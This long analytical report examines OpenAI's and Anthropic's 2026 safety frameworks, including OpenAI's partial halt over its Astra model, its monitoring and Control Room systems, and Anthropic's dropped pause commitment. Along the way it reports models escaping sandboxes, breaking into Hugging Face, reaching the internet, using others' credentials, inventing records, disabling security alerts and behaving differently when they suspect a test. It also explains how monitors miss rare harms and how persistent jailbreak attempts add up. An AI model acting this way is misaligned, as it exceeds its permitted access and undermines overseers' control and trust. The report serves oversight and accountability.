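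*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that under the guidelines another member of staff looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they start a plan for pausing every run that relies on that case.

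A veto is much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, because any one of these leaders can stop a run alone, while a sceptic on the group has to persuade the chief executive. But the guidelines have a narrower scope. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

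thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worried about the habit of enumerating risks and would have liked the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. His concern about enumeration applies to the Safeguards Report as well. A dissenter may find a missing route, but if everyone who reviews the argument works for the same company, they may share the same blind spots.

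### How well do safeguards hold?

Refusals can block plain requests but often fail against persistent users, so a company that relies only on refusals is assuming that dangerous users will give up. Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* reported from a 2026 summit in India that safeguards had improved but that persistent users could still get around them on many models. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, refused nearly all plain requests in a biological test, but in a broader test a persistent automated attacker got past its refusals almost half the time.

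Monitoring is meant to catch what refusals and isolation miss, but harmful actions are rare, which makes them hard to pick out. Suppose 10 of a million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then produces about 1,010 alerts, only about 1 in 100 of them real. OpenAI deals with this by using several layers of monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes that look for suspicious patterns inside the model, reviewer models that examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents that read the whole record before anyone calls in a human. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that the system added 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored, according to Help Net Security.

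OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test was easy because OpenAI had improved its monitoring in response to this same incident.

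A new incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training found a gap in the network isolation and reached the live internet, but the monitoring worked. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It has also built a control that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone must first notice the problem and give the order.

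Alignment is harder to measure than monitoring, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about whether they are in a test. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect the reverse. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But estimating residual risk requires knowing how often a model misbehaves, and a test can give the wrong rate even when it ranks models correctly.

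OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour that its standard tests don't cover. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Ordinary use has also revealed failures. One agent disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. A developer listing routes to harm probably wouldn't think of that failure, which is a good reason to monitor models in real use as well as test them beforehand.

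These results also go out of date. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, partly because newer models are better at spotting an artificial test. Even if the company can reuse a safeguard for the next model, it cannot assume that the old evidence still applies.

### Hosted models and released weights

Safeguards that are adequate for a hosted model can be inadequate if the developer publishes the model's weights. The developer can patch a weakness in a hosted model or withdraw the model, but it can't patch or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

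A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use or choose who has access, which rules out two of the table's three claims about malicious users. It can still claim that users cannot get dangerous help, but this is harder to defend because anyone can retrain the model. Refusals offer little protection against retraining. Removing dangerous material from the training data may offer more, because the model then has less dangerous knowledge. OpenAI therefore treats a release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and says its testers should consider retraining the model themselves, as an attacker would.

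Mistakes also last longer when weights are published. If a flaw causes an expected harm of $h$ each month and the developer needs $t$ months to find and fix it, the total expected harm is $h \times t$. In a hypothetical case where $h$ is 2 units, a host that fixes the flaw in two weeks limits the expected harm to 1 unit. If copies of published weights stay in use for three years, the expected harm is 72 units. For the developer to accept the same expected harm in both cases, the flaw would have to be 72 times less likely in the published model.

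This calculation leaves out the benefits of openness. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. His argument is reasonable where defenders gain more than attackers, for instance if thousands of security teams use a model to repair their own software. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where a defence such as a vaccine can take far longer to produce than the advice an attacker needs. If a developer publishes a model's weights and then finds that attackers gain more, it cannot withdraw them.

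### Can a developer judge its own safeguards?

OpenAI chooses which routes to harm it will consider, sets the target for each safeguard, runs the tests and decides whether the result is good enough, all while having a product to sell. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) made a similar criticism of Anthropic's first policy and called for ways to hold developers accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe. Internal dissents and vetoes help prevent carelessness, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

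Outside testing is the most obvious remedy. But in its framework, OpenAI promises third-party tests of its safeguards only if it decides that a release warrants them and good testers are available. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a firmer system, TechCentral reports. A standards body whose board has an independent majority would review frontier models from any country up to 30 days before release, though start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later developers could deploy a model in the United States only if it had passed.

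Published reports let outsiders check a company's reasoning. For models above the High threshold, OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards and its reasons for deployment, though it may redact or summarize the details. Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of a safeguard would help attackers. But readers then have to trust the company about the omitted details, which may be the ones they would dispute.

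Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem by seeing the confidential evidence themselves. In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, the company named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

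The terms make the assessors independent in some respects. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

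Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that none of the groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide problems. They may have a grievance, but they also know from working there what an assessor would need to see. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

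The assessments can therefore test some of OpenAI's most important claims, but OpenAI still makes the decision. For example, it would decide whether to continue training if Apollo found that monitors could not detect subversion.

Embedded assessors also don't set the standard that safeguards have to meet. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has proposed that the industry set one together, with agreed definitions of good evidence and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards. Under a later proposal, developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες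 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it calculated its published figures with its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

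## What happened when an OpenAI model reached the level that called for a halt?

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and continued the rest. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on the wording of its framework, which it had rewritten in 2025.

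### The halt clause before and after 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed further development of a model only if its risk score after mitigations was "high" or below. A model with critical abilities could therefore stay in development, but only if tests showed that mitigations had lowered its risk to that level. OpenAI made an exception for work that improves safety.

The 2023 framework includes a worked example that resembles what happened later. In it, OpenAI's staff find a better prompting technique and forecast that a new model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, when it finishes training. OpenAI stops training the model until it has mitigations that would keep the remaining risk at "high" or below. An outside auditor confirms that the mitigations are good enough before OpenAI resumes the work that would take the model to the critical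 level.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI stopped scoring the risk that remains after mitigations. It now promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Specifying a safeguard means describing what it must do, which can happen long before anyone builds it. Suppose OpenAI wrote that a Critical model may train only on computers disconnected from the internet, and that monitors must catch 99% of its escape attempts. The halt could end that day, even if the computers were still online and nobody had tested the monitors. Under the 2023 wording, the halt would have continued until both measures were working.

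A second rule in Version 2 closes much of this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the two rules, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, but any later work must take place under safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient. This is close to the 2023 promise, except that OpenAI no longer has to show a lower score, and the description no longer mentions an outside audit.

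The revision also made the Critical level in cybersecurity easier to reach. In 2023 a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, but since 2025 it has had to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can still qualify instead by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

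OpenAI put off defining the standard that safeguards must meet at the Critical level. Its table refers readers to an appendix for the High standard but gives no reference for the Critical one. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

### From the first warning to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the weights. Activities that met the controls could continue.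 OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model.

OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

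On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. According to the news agency AFP, the rollout of the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, began on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

OpenAI had already resumed its largest training run when it confirmed the rating, and it did not stop any further work in response. If OpenAI carried out the halt its framework calls for, it did so in August, when it still described Astra as only possibly Critical.

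### How much of the August pause came from the threshold?

Journalists attributed the pause to the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explained that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also said the framework required the slowdown.

OpenAI gave mixed explanations. On 18 August it cited both Astra's test results and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune reported that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its training infrastructure more secure.

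The dates suggest that the threshold did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI did not answer questions about when the pause began, according to the Australian newspaper Shepparton News. But the company described it as finished on 18 August, so if it lasted a full two weeks, it began by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical. Axios also reports that OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference had described a slowdown earlier in the same week as the announcement. One of them, Michael Dalton, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

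Early test results for Astra may still have influenced the decision, but only two narrower actions clearly followed from the threshold. OpenAI paused the Astra work that failed the new security requirements and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI had more than one reason for holding back the largest run. It describes such runs as training for future versions of Astra, and says it held them back while it raised the safety and security requirements for their training environment. It raised those requirements in response to both what its agents had done to Hugging Face and what Astra might be able to do.

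### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a test in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, while producing far less text. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack, although the test did not require it to find new ones.

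Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that began when a user opened a web page file. The attack broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

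These results are strong evidence that Astra could attack hardened software, but they don't quite show that it met the published definition of Critical. The definition requires working attacks on "many" critical systems without human help, while OpenAI's examples concern one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on its whole investigation, so it may have had further evidence. It also had little reason to exaggerate the danger, because a High rating would have required weaker safeguards. The Critical rating looks cautious, and if it was wrong, it called for stronger safeguards than necessary.

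### The safeguards behind the release

To protect against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be

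$$1 - (1 - 0.085)^8 \approx 51\%$$

If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of getting past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals at least once would exceed 50% by the second attempt. In practice, a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, which lowers the odds, but an attacker who learns from each failure may raise them. On top of the model's usual refusals, OpenAI added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, stricter refusals for accounts that seemed risky, and monitoring that follows suspicious users across conversations.

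OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most dangerous abilities. At launch, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work. It expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate users, including people whose work was unrelated to security.

To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It added honeypots, which are decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action the model had proposed, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

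Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the honeypot test around a failure it already knew about, and a clean record in one kind of test evidently did not carry over to all others. The UK AI Security Institute later found that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment.

OpenAI therefore also monitors what Astra does. Inside the company, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. A company facing strong commercial pressure would have reason to cut that extra computing, so OpenAI's decision to accept it is some evidence that it took the risk seriously.

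Similar monitors can interrupt customers' tasks. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. For developers who use the model through an API, the task stops.

### Did OpenAI keep to the halt clause?

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise and did more than the text required. The clause applies once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had done so until 1 September. By then it had specified the safeguards, built many of them and tested them, so it had already met the condition for ending a halt. It had also slowed down in August because it was unsure whether Astra had reached Critical. Although the clause requires only a specification, OpenAI kept workloads paused until their environments met the new requirements.

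Critics can answer that OpenAI became more certain about Astra's abilities on 1 September, but the abilities themselves had not changed. When OpenAI could not rule out that earlier models had reached High, it applied the High safeguards at once. By the same logic, the rule for Critical should have applied from 7 August. That rule is to "halt further development", which is broader than pausing the activities that fail a security check. On 18 August OpenAI was still describing requirements it had "defined and started implementing" over the preceding weeks, and some Astra training continued during that period. The smaller runs were partly meant to test safeguards, which the 2023 framework would have allowed, but the halt clause in version 2 has no exception for safety work.

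OpenAI probably satisfied the clause by the time it released Astra, since specifying safeguards is easy. Its conduct in August is harder to defend under the same wording. If doubt was enough to trigger the rule, OpenAI had to halt fully until it finished specifying safeguards, but it halted only partially. If the rule required more than doubt, OpenAI did not have to halt until September, and the partial halt was voluntary. OpenAI never wrote down how certain it had to be for the rule to apply, so the framework leaves both readings open.

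A complete halt might not have been safer. OpenAI needed to run Astra in secure environments to find out whether its monitors worked and whether the model respected restrictions. Stopping the unprotected work first was a sensible way to reduce the immediate danger without losing that evidence. But OpenAI could have written such a policy in advance, instead of promising a halt and then deciding what to exempt.

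Because the halt was partial, the Astra case is also weaker evidence against the idea that burdensome responses discourage companies from admitting that a model is dangerous. OpenAI did admit that its model had reached the level that called for a halt, but it could continue part of the work and satisfy the clause within weeks. It might not have been as candid under a rule that required it to stop everything for a year.

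### A Critical standard that OpenAI has not published

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before reaching Critical, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, still called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the basis for OpenAI's decision.

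OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026. It was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" on 28 September, when it published its guidelines on safety cases for training. It has since proposed industry-wide safety standards, which InfoCom describes, but these would not explain what OpenAI required of Astra.

The expectation was not a promise, and OpenAI may have had less warning than it hoped. The missing update still matters because a halt that ends when safeguards "would meet a Critical standard" depends on having that standard defined. OpenAI has published many of the individual controls it used for Astra, but it does not appear to have published the standard it judged them by, so outsiders cannot check whether the controls met it.

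In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the same test it uses for High models. When OpenAI introduced this phrase, the ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High standard for safeguards against misuse and misalignment was little more than a requirement to sufficiently minimize the risk, which would be the right requirement at any level of danger. The objection is stronger for Critical. If both levels have the same test, a Critical model needs better safeguards, but nobody outside the company can say how much better.

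OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its published rules. By November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Control Room is a central system that tracks these jobs. Before a model produces any output, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which refuses if someone has stopped the job. The models that monitor training can also order a stop. If Control Room itself fails, OpenAI's frontier research models stop producing output until it recovers. A Critical standard could include details like these, which would be much more informative than "sufficiently minimize."

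### The pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI paused or held back work at least seven times in 2026, and the Critical threshold clearly caused only one of the pauses.

| When | What OpenAI paused or withheld | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Unwanted actions during internal use |
| July | Use of frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident |
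| Two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Doubt about whether Astra was Critical |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New security and alignment requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |
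| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

The earliest case shows why incidents prompt many of these decisions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* explains that a model trained for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it worked for so long. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. No capability threshold could have triggered this pause, because the problem was how the model behaved.

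After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused risky jobs in its research clusters and reviewed each one before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed. In a lawsuit that California filed in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested that claim yet, but if it is even roughly right, OpenAI paused after only a small share of these incidents.

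In September, OpenAI paused training for 11 days after a model in training reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. It was the broadest pause of the year. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that a kill switch had also failed. According to The Insider, OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet by the time training resumed on 1 October.

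The framework did not require this stop. If safeguards turn out not to work as expected, OpenAI promises only to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did much more after its containment plainly failed than it did after a finding that Astra might be Critical. One likely reason is that an escape leaves a record that is hard to dispute, whereas a threshold finding depends on judgement about what a model might do. An incident also attracts regulators and journalists.

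OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did poorly in alignment tests. The company wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra succeeded a Critical model and was presumably Critical too, so the framework would have required safeguards against misalignment. The decision fits the framework in that sense, but it was a release hold based on how the model behaved. On 17 November OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

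These decisions show that OpenAI will stop expensive work when it sees something go wrong, which counts in its favour. They are weaker evidence of whether it would stop because of a danger that has not yet caused visible harm, the kind of danger the halt clause is meant for.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the next Critical model

On 5 November OpenAI released a second model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only High. The broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

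Researchers worked with the model, so these numbers do not measure what it could do alone, which is what the Critical definition concerns. They do show that the danger and the benefit come from the same ability. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes, and Mozilla began repairing Firefox. A company that had halted all work on Critical models would have left those flaws for someone else to find.

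OpenAI deployed GPT-6 Cyber but limited access to reduce the danger, although the framework calls for a halt at the level the model had reached. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorized security testing, could use the model. All approved customers of the programme got the less capable GPT-5.6 Cyber immediately, and OpenAI planned to give them GPT-6 Cyber within weeks.

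It is also consistent with the halt clause, because the clause can require a halt only once in each area. OpenAI must halt "until" it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Once it has done so for cybersecurity, the condition remains satisfied for every later cyber model, however much more capable, though those models still need safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. A stricter clause would require OpenAI to show, for each new Critical model, that the old specification is still adequate.

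OpenAI has not yet used the halt clauses for biology and AI self-improvement. Restricting access worked for cyber models partly because vetted defenders can use them to repair software. It would help less with self-improvement, because OpenAI itself is the most important user.

Exame reported on 24 November that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios some unreleased models were better than every released system at mathematics, science and AI research, and harder to control. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for the whole next generation of models.

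## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, six months before OpenAI had to work out what its own halt clause meant for Astra. The change was not a response to a dangerous model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025, and he did not think that current AI systems posed a high risk of catastrophe. His post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest account of the reasons, though he speaks there for himself and not for the company.

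### The promise and its exception

In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, which covered October 2024 to February 2026, it described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The 2024 text had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", but Anthropic did not automatically have to pause if a safeguard was late. By May 2025, if it could not put its ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready.

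Anthropic also loosened the terms around the promise. In version 2.0 it dropped the sixfold safety margin, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. It also dropped the tests it had fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed often and fixed ones could miss new dangers or prove too cautious. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that this made the red lines "more implicit and ambiguous" and left the judgement to a chief executive with every incentive to deploy. In version 2.1 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. In version 2.2 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it first applied those protections. It argued that the danger at this level came from large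 numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. Each change is defensible on its own, but together they made the promise easier to keep before a model put it to the test.

The promise always had an exception for competitors' conduct. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

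After 2024, Anthropic did not have to pause if a less careful rival with equally dangerous AI was ahead of it. It still had to stop if it reached a threshold first without adequate safeguards.

### Did Anthropic ever promise to pause?

Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, and people who followed it closely disagree about how much its promise to pause meant given that.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has the most specific complaint. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. An exchange that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* supports his account. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered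 that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the sentence in bold on the second page.

Hubinger now replies, in the comments on Karnofsky's post, that he was defending the clarity of the lines and never claimed that Anthropic would not move them. Habryka answers that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the condition whenever they like.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but he says a voluntary pause was not a core goal when he and METR developed the idea in 2023. He says they wanted to push companies to build safeguards quickly, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. When a commenter pointed out that his Carnegie essay promised to delay development "if needed", Karnofsky replied that it also recommended escape clauses. He also asked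 who had made important plans based on a promise, because he had seen few specifics.

On a plain reading of the texts, Anthropic publicly promised to pause under stated conditions, as Habryka says, and openly kept the power to rewrite those conditions, as Karnofsky says. It did not correct the people, including some of its own staff, who treated the promise as firm. Using the power to revise was not easy either, since the change took Karnofsky a year.

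### What took the promise's place

Under the old policy, one list of safeguards served as advice to the world, a standard for judging Anthropic's models and the company's own to-do list. Karnofsky wanted to separate these functions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore distinguishes what the company will do, regardless of what its competitors do, from what it thinks every developer should do. The table summarizes both, based on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

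| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more kinds of use; advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near level 4 on RAND's scale |
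| Models trusted with sensitive work that they could sabotage | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated AI research | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

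The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans widens towards the bottom of the table. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation on known weapons, but on automated AI research it promises a programme of work and says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the result.

A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists the company's goals, which Anthropic describes as public and "not hard commitments". Anthropic will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal merely because it missed it. By 2 April it had met two of the first goals by launching "moonshot" security projects to find unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers, and by finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a research project does not by itself protect a company against a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic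 replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. For each kind of threat, Anthropic must estimate in the report the risk that remains after safeguards and state whether a model has crossed a threshold. It must then explain whether the models' benefits justify the risks.

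This last step allows a large enough benefit to justify a large risk, whereas the old policy required the remaining risk to be acceptable regardless of the model's benefits. One benefit Anthropic may count is its own ability to do safety research at the frontier. If it argues for going ahead because competitors are just as dangerous, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to get governments to act.

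Anthropic has since changed the rules for reviewing and sharing the reports. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review. In July it stopped promising the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead, because some of the material had become too sensitive to share widely. The wider staff still receive a lightly redacted version.

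### Why a lone pause might not help

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

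An invented example shows what these premises need. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth, more careful one has a 0.5% chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is

$$1 - (0.98^4 \times 0.995) \approx 8.2\%$$

If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls only to 7.8%. If the others grow more dangerous without its research and example, and their risk rises to 2.2% each, the total rises to 8.5%. But if the pause alarms governments enough to bring the others down to 1.8% each, the total drops to 7.0%. The careful developer's own risk hardly affects the total, so the argument depends on how a pause would affect everyone else.

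Few critics dispute the first premise, but one commenter on Karnofsky's post objects to how Anthropic applies it. The commenter argues that "cautious" and "incautious" describe what developers do, so a cautious company that moves as fast as an incautious one to keep up is no longer cautious. In the example, its 0.5% would rise towards 2%.

The second premise is much easier to challenge. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted governments to solve the problem Anthropic complains about.

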